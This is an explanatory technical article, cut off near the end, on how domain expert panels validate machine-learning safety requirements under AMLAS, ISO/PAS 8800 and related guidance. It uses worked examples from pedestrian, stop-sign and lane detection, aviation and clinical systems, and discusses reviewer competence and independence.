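# Domain expert review as evidence that machine-learning safety requirements are valid and complete

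## What ML safety requirements are and why they need validating

A machine-learning (ML) safety requirement is a measurable condition that a trained model must meet for the system around it to stay safe. For example, a requirement might be "The model shall find at least 97% of pedestrians within 50 metres in daylight." Ordinary safety software comes with a written specification that engineers can check the program against line by line. A model learns from labelled examples instead, and much of what it should do stays implicit in those examples. This is useful for tasks that nobody can write down as rules, such as recognising a person in a photograph, but it is a problem for safety because accidents are rare and a dataset may hold hardly any of the situations that lead to them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues,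 2021) describes the University of York's method for building a safety argument around an ML component. The method therefore includes concrete requirements against which developers build and test the model.

Writing ML safety requirements involves translating between safety engineers, who describe collisions and missed tumours, and model developers, who work with detection rates and pixels. A mistake in this translation carries into both the training data and the tests, so later checks are unlikely to expose it. Developers therefore often ask domain experts, such as clinicians or driver-safety engineers, to confirm the translation, and then cite the experts' verdict as evidence that the system is safe.

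### Safety cases and their notation

The verdict goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The wider term "assurance case" also covers other properties, such as security. Standards and regulations for nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control all require safety cases, according to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025).

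The use and the environment belong in the definition because the same model can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. Safety depends less on a cancer-screening model if an independent clinician checks its output. For vehicles, engineers call the stated operating conditions the operational design domain (ODD). *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains that BMW's first system to let the driver look away from the road works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A safety argument for those conditions does not show that the system is safe on country roads at 90 km/h.

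Safety engineers commonly draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram standard that began at York in the 1990s. GSN has six main elements. The examples below follow the AMLAS argument templates and describe a car that must stop for pedestrians.

| Element | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (claim) | A statement the argument has to support | The object detection component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment |
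| Strategy | How a claim breaks down into smaller claims | Argue separately about developing the component and deploying it |
| Solution (evidence) | A document or result that supports a claim | The results of validating the requirements |
| Context | Information that fixes what a claim means | The description of the roads, weather and traffic |
| Assumption | A statement the argument relies on without supporting it | The vehicle-level analysis gave the component the right requirements |
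| Justification | The reason for choosing a strategy or a kind of evidence | Why the team validated the requirements in the way it did |

GSN also has a small black square, called an assurance claim point, which marks where the reader needs a further argument for trusting a step or a piece of evidence. Safety engineers call this further argument a confidence argument.

### From a hazard to a number

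Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the translation with a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The hazard is that the car hits someone who is crossing. A hazard analysis would turn this into a system safety requirement on the whole vehicle, for instance that it shall stop before an occupied crossing. Several parts of the vehicle help meet that requirement, and the part of it assigned to the ML component is called its allocated safety requirement. In the AMLAS example, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the object detection component shall identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position.

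Nothing in that sentence depends on machine learning. Hawkins and colleagues deliberately keep ML metrics out of the allocated requirement, so that it records what the component must do for the vehicle, whatever technology the developers choose. They also want the requirement to reflect the rest of the design. For example, if a separate radar channel can also stop the car, the requirement on the camera model may be less strict.

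An object detector marks what it finds by drawing rectangles, called bounding boxes, on the camera image, so the ML safety requirement must define "in their correct position" in terms of those boxes. The AMLAS version requires every box produced to be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. For a pedestrian who fills 40 by 100 pixels, the box can be up to 44 by 110 pixels.

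Hawkins and colleagues then refine this into performance requirements and robustness requirements, and every set of ML safety requirements must contain both. Performance requirements set a required level for a quantitative measure. Their examples are that the component shall locate the specified feature to within 5 pixels, and that it shall identify the presence of any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Robustness requirements cover inputs that differ from the training data but still resemble it, for example because the road has flooded or a sensor has degraded. Their examples of these are that the component shall perform as required across the defined range of lighting, and that it shall identify a person whatever their pose.

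The number of conditions a robustness requirement must cover grows quickly. Paterson and colleagues list six environmental features for a stop-sign detector. Rain, fog and glare angle have four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign have three each, which makes 1,728 combinations. The list does not include snow. Whether it should depends on where the car will drive, and someone who knows those roads can judge that better than someone who knows the model.

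Between the hazard and this requirement, the 50 metres has dropped out, "on or close to the crossing" has become "the defined area", and the unqualified instruction to identify pedestrians has become a figure of 0.93. Some such number is unavoidable. Werling and colleagues consider a very similar requirement, to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres with a position error of at most 1 metre, and point out that no current perception system can meet it with certainty. Intensive testing will always turn up violations, however much the developers improve the system. Someone must therefore decide how many violations are tolerable, which is a judgement about risk to people even though it looks like a technical setting in the requirement.

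Before automation, a qualified driver or clinician interpreted vague standards of acceptable risk case by case and answered for the result, and nobody had to write the judgement down. Hawkins and colleagues observe that this interpretation now has to happen at design time, typically in repeated exchanges between domain experts and developers. They use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people implicitly intend a component to do and the explicit requirements its developers work from. They say that in open settings such as public roads, it is very hard to write even a credible set of concrete requirements, let alone a complete one.

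### Passing every test against the wrong requirement

Verification shows that the model meets the requirements as written, while validation shows that those requirements are the right ones for safe operation. A model can pass verification and still be dangerous, as the crossing example shows.

A model can satisfy the 10% rule and still fail to detect many pedestrians, because the rule applies only to the boxes the model produces. If a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians and the model draws boxes within tolerance around 600 of them, it scores 100% against the requirement even if it misses the other 400.

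Whether the later requirement to identify any person present, with an accuracy of at least 0.93, closes that hole depends on how the testers count. If they score each video frame as right or wrong, and 95 of every 100 test frames show an empty crossing, a model that never reports anybody is right 95% of the time and passes. Other requirements in the set, read strictly, might catch this model, and Hawkins and colleagues offer the set as an illustration, not as a finished specification. But a busy reader would take the 0.93 as the safety guarantee, which it isn't if accuracy is scored frame by frame.

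Error rates also don't show how harmful each error is. Hawkins and colleagues compare a model that misreads a 40 mph sign as 30 mph with one that misreads it as 70 mph. Both count as one error, but only the second is likely to kill someone.

More testing would not help in any of these cases, because a test set ten times larger would only measure compliance with the same requirement more precisely. Someone can find the fault only by comparing the requirement with actual conditions on the road.

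Sometimes the allocated requirement itself is wrong. Suppose a car takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². From 50 km/h it needs about 33 metres to stop, so detection at 50 metres is early enough. From 80 km/h it needs about 72 metres, so even flawless detection at 50 metres is too late. AMLAS leaves this kind of error to the vehicle-level safety process and records as an assumption that the allocated requirement is correct.

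### The AMLAS stages and the place of expert review

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) has six stages, which run alongside the development of the ML component. Stage 1 sets the scope: the system, its environment and the safety requirements allocated to the component. Stage 2 turns those requirements into ML safety requirements. Stage 3 covers the data for training and testing, stage 4 the training of the model, and stage 5 its verification on data not used in development. In stage 6, the team integrates the model into the system and tests it there. The team can return to earlier stages as problems appear. For example, if verification shows that the model fails in fog, the team may gather more foggy images or may have to reconsider the requirement.

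Each stage produces documents, which AMLAS calls artefacts and labels with letters. Stage 2 starts from artefact [E], the allocated safety requirements, and has three activities, numbered 3 to 5 because the numbering runs on from stage 1:

- **Activity 3, develop.** The team writes the ML safety requirements, artefact [H], and makes explicit any assumptions about the system or environment that surface on the way.
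- **Activity 4, validate.** The team checks [H] against the intent of [E], for the defined system and environment, and documents the outcome as the validation results, artefact [J].
- **Activity 5, argue.** The team assembles the ML safety requirements argument, artefact [K], in which [J] is the evidence that [H] is a valid development of [E].

[J] is therefore very important. If the requirements are wrong, the data, the trained model and the verification results may all be free of faults and still support the wrong claim.

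Hawkins and colleagues give Activity 4 less than half a page. They name two common approaches, with one bullet point each. In expert review, domain experts read all the documentation to make sure the requirements will result in safe operation. In simulation, developers build a system that meets the requirements and observe how it performs in simulated scenarios. The guidance on this activity doesn't specify how many experts to ask, which fields they should come from, what to ask them, or what to do when they disagree. It requires the team to document the results but doesn't define what the document should contain.

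The 2025 journal version by Paterson and colleagues, published four years later, barely changes this position and again gives each approach one sentence. In stage 2 of its stop-sign example, domain experts help set the operating limits, but that part includes no review of the finished requirements. The paper does narrow the method's scope to conventional trained models such as image classifiers, and generative systems such as large language models are not its main focus. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy keeps AMLAS available online. Its *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page also offers a prototype tool, dated May 2022, that generates the safety case as the user works through the activities.

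### Road vehicles: ISO/PAS 8800

In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, for carmakers. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. This one extends two older standards to AI: ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as built but not well enough for the situation. Clause 9 covers how to derive what the document calls AI safety requirements, and the part on metrics and thresholds takes up about one of the document's 172 pages. Hazard analysis is outside the document's scope, and ISO leaves it to the vehicle-level standards.

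*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide for the British standards body BSI, sets out what the clause requires. The developer must aim for a "complete and consistent" set of requirements. Each one must trace to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of poor performance. The developer must also justify the claim that the refined requirements are reasonable, and must report any part of the input space where the system meets them only partly or not at all. Hawkins does not list a specific method for this justification, so expert review is one of several options.

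Published examples suggest that the justification needs careful reading. Paterson and colleagues require the probability of reporting a stop sign where none exists to be less than 1% in each frame. In Hawkins's version of the same example, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean the same limit, or it could allow false detections in 98 frames out of 100, and no test of the model could reveal which the author meant.

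In a second case, engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm derive nine requirements for a module that decides whether a car is inside its ODD (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*). One requirement sets a minimum classification accuracy of 99% and a maximum of one false classification in ten hours. Another requires the module to compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a classification, five a second makes 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors in that time, but the same requirement allows only one. Abbaspour and colleagues present the list as a proof of concept and expect developers to tighten the figures whenever measured risk exceeds the target. Still, a test team that checked only the percentage could pass a module that far exceeded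 the ten-hour limit.

Werling and colleagues argue that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. They say the existing standards do not explain how to do this for cars that drive themselves while the driver looks away. If they are right, a reviewer who asks where a figure such as 0.93 came from may not find the answer in any standard.

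The word "validation" also has different meanings across these documents. In ISO/PAS 8800, "AI system safety validation" means confirming that the AI system fulfils its allocated requirements once it is part of the vehicle, which assumes that those requirements are right. ML developers use a "validation dataset" to evaluate a model during development. Neither term refers to checking whether the requirements themselves are right.

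The 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800 is still the published text, but ISO is replacing it. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026 and has since abandoned two preliminary projects for a revised specification. On 7 October 2026 the committee added two new projects to its work programme, both for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the vocabulary. *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts will give the detail for particular methods such as machine learning.

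## What the reviewers are asked to establish

AMLAS asks domain experts to confirm that the ML safety requirements will result in safe operation. The answer to a single question such as "Are these requirements valid and complete?" would mean little, because reviewers can say yes for different reasons. If the system must identify pedestrians with an accuracy of at least 0.93, a driver-safety engineer might say yes because the requirement covers every pedestrian in the defined area, and an ML engineer because accuracy is easy to measure. The safety case would then contain two favourable verdicts, although neither reviewer had considered whether 0.93 was high enough.

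York's guidance for whole autonomous systems, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), is more specific. It tells teams to check, for each higher-level requirement, that correctly implementing the lower-level ones would satisfy it. Teams must also explain why the link between two requirements is sufficient, not just state that it exists. This covers the translation of requirements from one level to the next, but reviewers of ML requirements also need to consider thresholds, operating conditions and assumptions, so the general question splits into six narrower ones.

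| Question | Documents needed | Who can answer | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Translation:** does the ML version keep everything in each allocated requirement? | Allocated requirements [E], ML safety requirements [H], the reason for each link between them | Domain expert and ML engineer together | Judgement about meaning, calculation for units and metrics |
| **Threshold:** would a model that just meets the figure keep the risk acceptable? | Risk target, system design, derivation of the figure | Safety engineer, with domain experts checking the inputs | Calculation, once people have agreed the tolerable risk |
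| **Consistency:** do the requirements agree with one another? | All of [H], with definitions of the metrics | ML or requirements engineer | Logic and calculation |
| **Failure modes:** does a requirement limit each identified way of failing? | Hazard analysis, list of possible wrong outputs | Safety engineer for coverage, domain expert for consequences | Comparison with the list, then judgement |
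| **Conditions:** do the requirements cover each relevant part of the ODD? | ODD specification, list of exclusions with reasons | Domain expert and ML engineer together | Comparison with the list, then judgement or experiment |
| **Assumptions:** do they hold in practice? | List of assumptions, operating procedures, field records | People who work in the setting | Observation or experiment |

### Translation, thresholds and consistency

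The stop-sign example of Paterson and colleagues shows how a translation can lose part of a requirement. The vehicle analysis requires the detector to detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The ML version replaces all three with a single performance requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This metric combines how many signs the model finds, how many false alarms it raises and how well its boxes fit, so a strength in one can offset a weakness in another. A model that never raises a false alarm but finds the sign in only 90% of frames can score 0.90 and pass, even though the allocated requirement is 95%.

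Paterson and colleagues recognise that the team must justify the 0.90. For the position requirement, they propose showing that any box that fails the metric also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. A reviewer should ask for the converse, that any box that breaks the limit also fails the metric, because the safety argument depends on every model that passes the metric meeting the limit. The proposed check would succeed even if the metric were so lenient that only wildly misplaced boxes failed it.

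Units can also change when one requirement is derived from another. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives requirements for a camera model that finds lane markings to keep a car in the centre of its lane. The car's estimate of its sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. From this, the paper derives a requirement that the mean squared error of the detected markings be less than 0.66 metres. But mean squared error is measured in square metres. If every marking is 0.8 metres out, the mean squared error is 0.64 square metres, and the model passes despite exceeding the original limit in every frame. The paper's traceability table links the two requirements and gives a reason, so a reviewer who checked only that the links existed would not notice the change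 in units.

Sometimes part of an allocated requirement does not belong in the ML version. AMLAS (Hawkins et al.) gives the example of a response-time target, which depends on the hardware as well as the model. The team must record such omissions in a justification, labelled J2.1, and the system safety process must deal with them. A reviewer who finds something missing should therefore check whether J2.1 mentions it and whether someone else has taken responsibility for it.

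The threshold question depends mainly on calculation. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) considers a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The target allows the ML component to fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The component examines 12 images and confirms the sign if the model finds it in at least six. Pai calculates that the model could miss the sign in about 12% of images and still meet the target, and sets the requirement at 10%.

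A pilot's experience is more useful for checking the calculation's inputs, such as the three seconds allowed for the crew to react and the average of two no-entry signs per flight, than for judging its result. If a pilot finds a 10% miss rate alarming, that impression should not outweigh the calculation. The tolerable risk also depends partly on judgement. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues say it can come from comparison with an existing system, from standards, or from the views of people who know the setting well.

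Checking that requirements are consistent takes little domain expertise. Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate that the lane model may make errors in at most 2.7% of frames, which requires an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then set the accuracy requirement at 0.889, citing other safeguards in the design and the results of offline tests. However, they still use the 2.7% limit to derive two further requirements, which are that recall (the share of real markings that the model finds) must exceed 0.910 and precision (the share of reported markings that are real) must exceed 0.995.

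Suppose every frame shows a marking, and the model finds 92% of the markings with no false detections. It meets all three requirements but makes errors in 8% of frames, about three times the calculated limit. The lower accuracy figure may be defensible, but a reviewer would need to know how much the other safeguards contribute and which error limit applies.

### Failure modes and operating conditions

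To check failure modes, reviewers can list the wrong outputs that have been identified and look for a requirement that limits each one. Shahbeigi and colleagues list four for the lane model. It can miss a real marking, report one where none exists, or mistake something else for a marking, either nearer to the car than the real one or further away. The requirements also need to limit how long an error lasts, since a car can often tolerate one bad frame but not a hundred in a row.

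Shahbeigi and colleagues recommend refining the failure modes with domain experts, because the same error can be harmless on one road and dangerous on another. An expert might question the paper's ranking, which leaves detecting a marking too far away out of the most dangerous group. If the car steers for the midpoint between two markings, placing one of them a metre too far away or a metre too near moves the midpoint by half a metre, in opposite directions. There may be a good reason to treat the two errors differently, but the reviewers should ask for it.

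The same paper proposes a way to build the list for operating conditions. Shahbeigi and colleagues arrange the ODD as a tree of attributes, such as weather and road surface, and divide it into partial operational domains (PODs), each a narrower set of conditions. The team starts with one POD, such as a highway in sunshine, and writes performance requirements for it. It then adds another, such as the same highway in rain, and states which requirements apply there. The team repeats this step until the PODs cover every part of the ODD that is relevant to the model.

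Some attributes are irrelevant to the model, and including them in PODs would multiply the combinations for no benefit. Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest that road surface quality belongs in the PODs of a lane detector but that air temperature may not. The team leaves such attributes in the ODD and tags them as excluded, so every attribute should either appear in a POD or have a tag. If an ODD has 40 attributes, and 31 appear in PODs and seven have tags, the reviewers should report the other two as findings.

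The tags also give experts something specific to challenge. An engineer who has driven test cars through northern winters might object to excluding temperature, because frost can form in front of the camera. Without the tag, perhaps nobody would notice that the team had decided to exclude it.

The proposal is at an early stage, and Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the detailed method for specifying PODs to later work. A team could also cover every attribute without considering them in combination. One POD might describe rain by day and another a clear night, which covers both rain and darkness but not rain at night. Situation coverage testing addresses such combinations.

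The attributes may also be too broad. SACE (Hawkins et al.) describes an office robot whose operating model lists "walls". Some sensors cannot detect a translucent wall, so the list needs to include the wall material. The model for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area may need separate entries for children and adults. Reviewers should therefore ask whether any listed item covers cases that the system would need to handle differently from one another.

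In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) raise a more basic objection to relying on such lists. They argue that people describe an operating domain in terms of roads and weather, whereas a model works on arrays of numbers. They show an object detector identifying street art on a building as a bus, and few drivers would list murals as a difficult condition. Ryan and McDermid fear that heavy reliance on human descriptions creates false confidence. They propose probing the model to find where it works, although they are unsure how feasible this is. The ODD check is still useful, since a missing attribute is still a gap, but their argument does mean that domain experts can't answer the conditions question alone. ML engineers need to add conditions they have found by experiment.

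### Relative and absolute completeness

Requirements have relative completeness if they cover every item on a stated list, such as the identified hazards or the attributes of the operational design domain. Absolute completeness would mean covering everything that could matter. The stop-sign requirements, for example, have only relative completeness, because their list of conditions omits snow.

Reviewers can confirm relative completeness by checking each item on the list of identified hazards and conditions. They cannot check hazards and conditions that nobody has thought of. An expert can prove that the list is incomplete by naming a missing condition, but failing to think of one does not prove that the list is complete.

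In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues say that a setting as open as an urban street has too many scenarios for anyone to list. The scenarios left out are a particular concern because the team doesn't analyse their safety and so puts no specific protection in place for them. SACE recommends reducing their number by involving a range of experienced reviewers, simulating the listed scenarios so that everyone understands them, and comparing the list with records from systems already in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) similarly limits the aim of testing to covering all the essential scenarios set out in the original design.

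A review can show that requirements are "complete", the word used in ISO/PAS 8800, only relative to a stated reference such as a hazard log, so the verdict should say what the requirements were checked against. For example, a reviewer could write, "The requirements address all 23 failure modes in version 4 of the hazard log, and all 40 ODD attributes either appear in a POD or have a justified exclusion." Another person can check that statement, and if version 5 of the log adds a failure mode, someone must review the requirements again.

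### The semantic gap

People can forget requirements, but they also can't always express what they want a system to do as a list. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) traces the semantic gap between intention and specification to three causes: the environment is complex and keeps changing, the system is complex and may behave unpredictably, and the machine takes over decisions that once relied on human judgement.

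One of their examples is AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) to intensive-care doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It uses 48 recorded variables to place each patient in one of 750 states, and does not take into account how the patient reached that state. Patients also lose fluid in ways that the electronic record does not capture. Burton and colleagues warn that the system might therefore recommend more fluid when a doctor at the bedside could see that the patient already had too much.

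Reviewers could confirm that the requirements address all 48 variables and still miss this danger, because the variables do not include the relevant information. A doctor might notice it by imagining a particular patient. Reviewers therefore need time to work through realistic cases as well as the coverage tables.

Experts may also disagree about the intention itself. Burton and colleagues note that doctors still debate the best treatment for sepsis, including how to balance fluids and vasopressors. If two reviewers disagree about a dose limit for this reason, rewording the requirement won't resolve their disagreement. Someone must decide which clinical policy the system should follow, and the reviewers can then check the requirement against that policy.

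Machine learning doesn't remove the semantic gap, although *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that developers often choose it for domains they cannot fully specify. Burton and colleagues argue that learning from examples only moves the problem, since developers must then show that the learned behaviour matches what people intended. According to *Safe AI* (2022), semantic gaps also lead to inadequate criteria for acceptable safety and to doubt about whether a safety case reflects the system's actual safety.

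Developers usually narrow the gap by restricting the system. They can keep a car to mapped streets, forbid overtaking or require a driver to supervise. This makes the review easier because there are fewer conditions to consider, but it also makes the system less useful. Restriction can also introduce new problems. For example, AI Clinician uses only recorded numbers, which makes it simpler but prevents it from detecting that a patient is overloaded with fluid.

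### Assumptions, including A1.1

Requirements also depend on facts about the setting that the development team may never have checked. For instance, Pai assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for a no-entry sign. Airport ground staff could say whether that is true of their taxiways, including during building work.

Reviewers can't confirm some assumptions without an experiment. Pai's calculation treats the 12 images as independent, meaning that a miss in one image doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. With a 10% miss rate, the chance of missing the sign in at least seven of the 12 is then about 1 in 20,000. But the images come from one camera in the same weather. At the extreme, if the model either finds the sign in all 12 or misses it in all 12, the chance of failure is 1 in 10. Experts may suspect that misses cluster in fog, but only recorded approaches to real signs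 would show how strongly. Likewise, if the requirements for a medical system assume that doctors will catch its mistakes, the team could include some wrong recommendations in a simulated trial and count how many the doctors reject.

The assumption with the widest consequences, labelled A1.1 in AMLAS, is that the allocated requirements are correct. Hawkins and colleagues treat this as an assumption because it depends on the whole system, including its speed, brakes and other sensors, which the component's safety case does not cover. They say that the overall system's safety case should contain the argument and evidence for it. A favourable review therefore supports the ML safety requirements only on the condition that the allocated requirements are correct.

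Mistakes do occur at this level. While adapting the aircraft example from earlier published work, Pai found errors in its fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to combinations of causes. The earlier analysis treated a missing alert as equivalent to losing the alert function, but an alert can also fail to appear while all the equipment is running normally, because the model has not recognised the sign. Reviewers who only compared the ML requirements with the allocated ones would have had no reason to question the earlier analysis.

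Domain experts are well placed to notice such errors, even though AMLAS puts those errors outside the ML argument. A reviewer might realise, for example, that the 50-metre detection distance is too short for a car travelling at 80 km/h. If the ML team changed only its own requirement to 80 metres, the vehicle's safety case would still contain the wrong figure, and other engineers may have designed the braking and planning software around it. The change might also be the wrong solution, since a lower speed limit or a longer-range radar could be safer than requiring a longer detection distance from the camera.

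Instead, the reviewer should record a finding against the allocated requirement [E] and send it to the team responsible for system safety. York's guidance already requires similar feedback. In AMLAS, new failure modes found while analysing the model go back to the system-level assessment, which may change a hazard's risk rating. In SACE, requirements discovered at a lower level go back up so that engineers can allocate them to the right components. Once the system team has corrected [E], the ML team revises [H], and the reviewers repeat every check that relied on the old version.

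Until then, the validation results should state that A1.1 does not hold for that requirement. Reviewers can still report that the ML version is a faithful translation, but nobody should cite their verdict as evidence that the car will stop in time.

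## Choosing the reviewers and running the review

No single profession can answer all six questions about a set of ML safety requirements, so the team first has to assemble a panel. Between them, its members need to know the setting where the system will operate, system safety, machine learning, and the daily work of the system's users. One person may cover two of these areas, but the team should be able to name who covers each.

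### The knowledge the panel needs

AMLAS gives little help with choosing the panel. For *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) took two healthcare companies through the method in a series of workshops. One makes a model that acts as the second reader of mammograms, and the other makes one that identifies patients at high risk of needing unplanned care. The discussions showed how important it is to include health professionals. Laher and colleagues note that AMLAS allows for this but does not say explicitly where they should take part.

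Both companies judged safety mostly by performance metrics, and neither explicitly derived its ML requirements from system-level ones. The second company required that the model miss no extreme events, such as death, and that its "area under the curve" be above 0.80. The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who will need unplanned care than to a random patient who won't. It does not determine how many at-risk patients the model misses, because that depends on the score at which the company decides to act. An ML engineer can explain this, a clinician can say what happens to a patient the model misses, and a safety engineer can ask which system requirement the 0.80 came from.

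Users often know things that senior specialists do not. An intensive-care consultant may know the right dose range for a drug but not how many alarms the bedside nurse already hears in an hour. The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* gives examples of what users might contribute to the design of an autonomous infusion pump. They might point out that staff must keep up the skills they need to take over when the pump fails, and that its alerts must not overwhelm them.

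Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, describe a two-armed robot that holds patients with limited upper-body strength in position for an X-ray. Clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives worked out the procedure together. The hazard analysis then found that many dangers came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the state of the system, rather than from broken parts, which a panel of engineers alone might have concentrated on.

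For the pedestrian detector in the crossing example, a reasonable panel would have five members: a driver-safety engineer, a researcher who studies pedestrian behaviour, a system safety engineer, an ML engineer from another project and a test driver. A moderator, who neither wrote the requirements nor reviews them, runs the process.

### Showing that reviewers are competent

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), part 2 of ISO 26262, requires carmakers to ensure that people's competence is "commensurate with their responsibilities". The English health service's standards are more specific. DCB0129, for manufacturers of health IT, and DCB0160, for organisations that use it, both require the organisation to nominate a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer must be a senior clinician with current professional registration,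 for instance with the General Medical Council, and enough training in clinical safety and risk management.

Registration shows that the officer can practise, and the training shows that they can analyse risk, but neither shows that they know a particular setting. A senior orthopaedic surgeon could meet both conditions without ever having read a mammogram. The team should therefore record competence separately for each question a reviewer answers. An entry might read: "Operating conditions: 11 years testing driver-assistance cameras, including four winters in northern Sweden. Not competent to judge ML metrics." The entry includes the limit so that readers don't count this reviewer's approval as support for a metric.

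The NHS rules may change. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that focus groups found gaps in the standards, including on AI. In the consultation, NHS England asks what minimum qualifications safety officers should have, and whether experienced people without professional registration should be able to take the role. It also lists protected time as support that officers might need.

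Lack of time is a serious problem for reviewers. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* describes an August 2026 analysis of English hospital trusts and local health boards. These organisations used 14,848 digital technologies, of which 70% had no documented safety assurance. The 211 organisations that responded had an average of one full-time safety officer each, or about one for every 70 technologies. With 220 working days in a year, an officer could spend about three days a year on each technology. The organisations' comments suggested that officers had even less time, since most did the work alongside another job. A team choosing reviewers should therefore agree the hours with them and their managers before relying on their qualifications.

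### Independence from the authors

ISO 26262 defines four levels of independence for its "confirmation measures", which are reviews of key safety documents, audits of the process, and an assessment of whether the product achieves functional safety. 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a translated trade article, explains the levels. The required level rises with the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A to D that reflects how severe a hazard is, how often people are exposed to it and how well they can control it. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the same four labels for a different scale.

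| Level | ISO 26262, according to 42how | R-BED |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | The check is advisable; if it takes place, someone other than the author does it | The team that builds or operates the system assesses itself |
| I1 | Someone other than the author must do it | A separate team in the same reporting line |
| I2 | Someone from another team, with a different direct superior | A function inside the organisation with its own reporting line |
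| I3 | Someone from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product | An external party with no commercial dependence on the outcome |

A domain expert review of ML requirements is not a confirmation measure. 42how explains that confirmation reviews and audits check whether the work follows the standard, while the assessment judges whether the safety measures are suitable. *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) notes that ISO 26262 calls for independence only in confirmation measures. A team can still borrow the independence levels to describe how independent each reviewer is from the requirements' authors. It should define each level it uses, because an "I1" reviewer could be on the author's own team under ISO 26262 but must belong to a separate team under R-BED.

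NHS England sets conditions on who can be a safety officer but doesn't describe any required independence from the authors. The manufacturer nominates its own officer, who may develop the hazard log and safety case report and also evaluate the evidence that risks are under control. The PRSB, which develops standards for care records, says the officer's role is to use clinical experience to judge whether the risk management was appropriate and effective. The person making that judgement understands patients but may be judging their own work. For a review of ML requirements, a team can combine the two approaches by specifying what each reviewer needs to know and how independent they must be of the authors.

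Reviewers from different organisations can still miss the same things. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) lists three kinds of independence given in the IEEE 1012 standard: technical, managerial and financial. It also cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote versions of the same program, and the versions' failures were still correlated. Suppose two reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a particular gap. Both will miss it 9% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but 30% of the time if they trained together and always overlook the same things, even if they work for different companies.

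### When experts validate their own figures

Domain experts often help write the requirements as well as review them. Hawkins and colleagues expect system safety requirements, including targets for acceptable risk, to come from domain experts or regulations. They also expect domain experts to help developers interpret those targets, and they name expert review as a way to validate the result. The University of York page also describes stakeholder input as a way to both elicit and validate safety requirements, though not as a standalone approach.

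Validation can become circular when the expert who supplied the information for a requirement also reviews it. Suppose a driver-safety engineer tells the team to expect rain of up to 10 mm an hour, and the team writes a robustness requirement for 0 to 10 mm an hour. At the review, the same engineer confirms the range. Her approval shows that the team correctly recorded what she said, which is worth checking. But it provides almost no evidence that 10 mm is right, because if she forgot about summer cloudbursts the first time, she is likely to forget them again.

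The same problem can make a panel look more unanimous than it is. If three of the five reviewers helped to set the range, a unanimous approval includes at most two independent judgements. It may include none if the other two saw the figure with a respected colleague's name beside it before forming their own view.

To avoid this, the team should record who supplied each figure, and the moderator should assign each one to at least one competent reviewer who had no part in setting it. That reviewer writes down a range before seeing the team's. If the reviewer writes 0 to 40 mm, the difference from the team's range is a finding, whoever is right, and rainfall records for the intended roads can help settle it. The engineer who supplied the original figure can attend and explain her reasons, but her approval should not count as validation.

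In a small field, the team may already have consulted everyone with the relevant knowledge. The team should then state this in the validation results and rely more heavily on records or experiments for those figures.

### The review package and entry criteria

AMLAS tells domain experts to review "all documentation", which could mean hundreds of pages. The moderator should send what the panel needs to answer its questions:

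- the system safety requirements [A], with the criteria for acceptable risk
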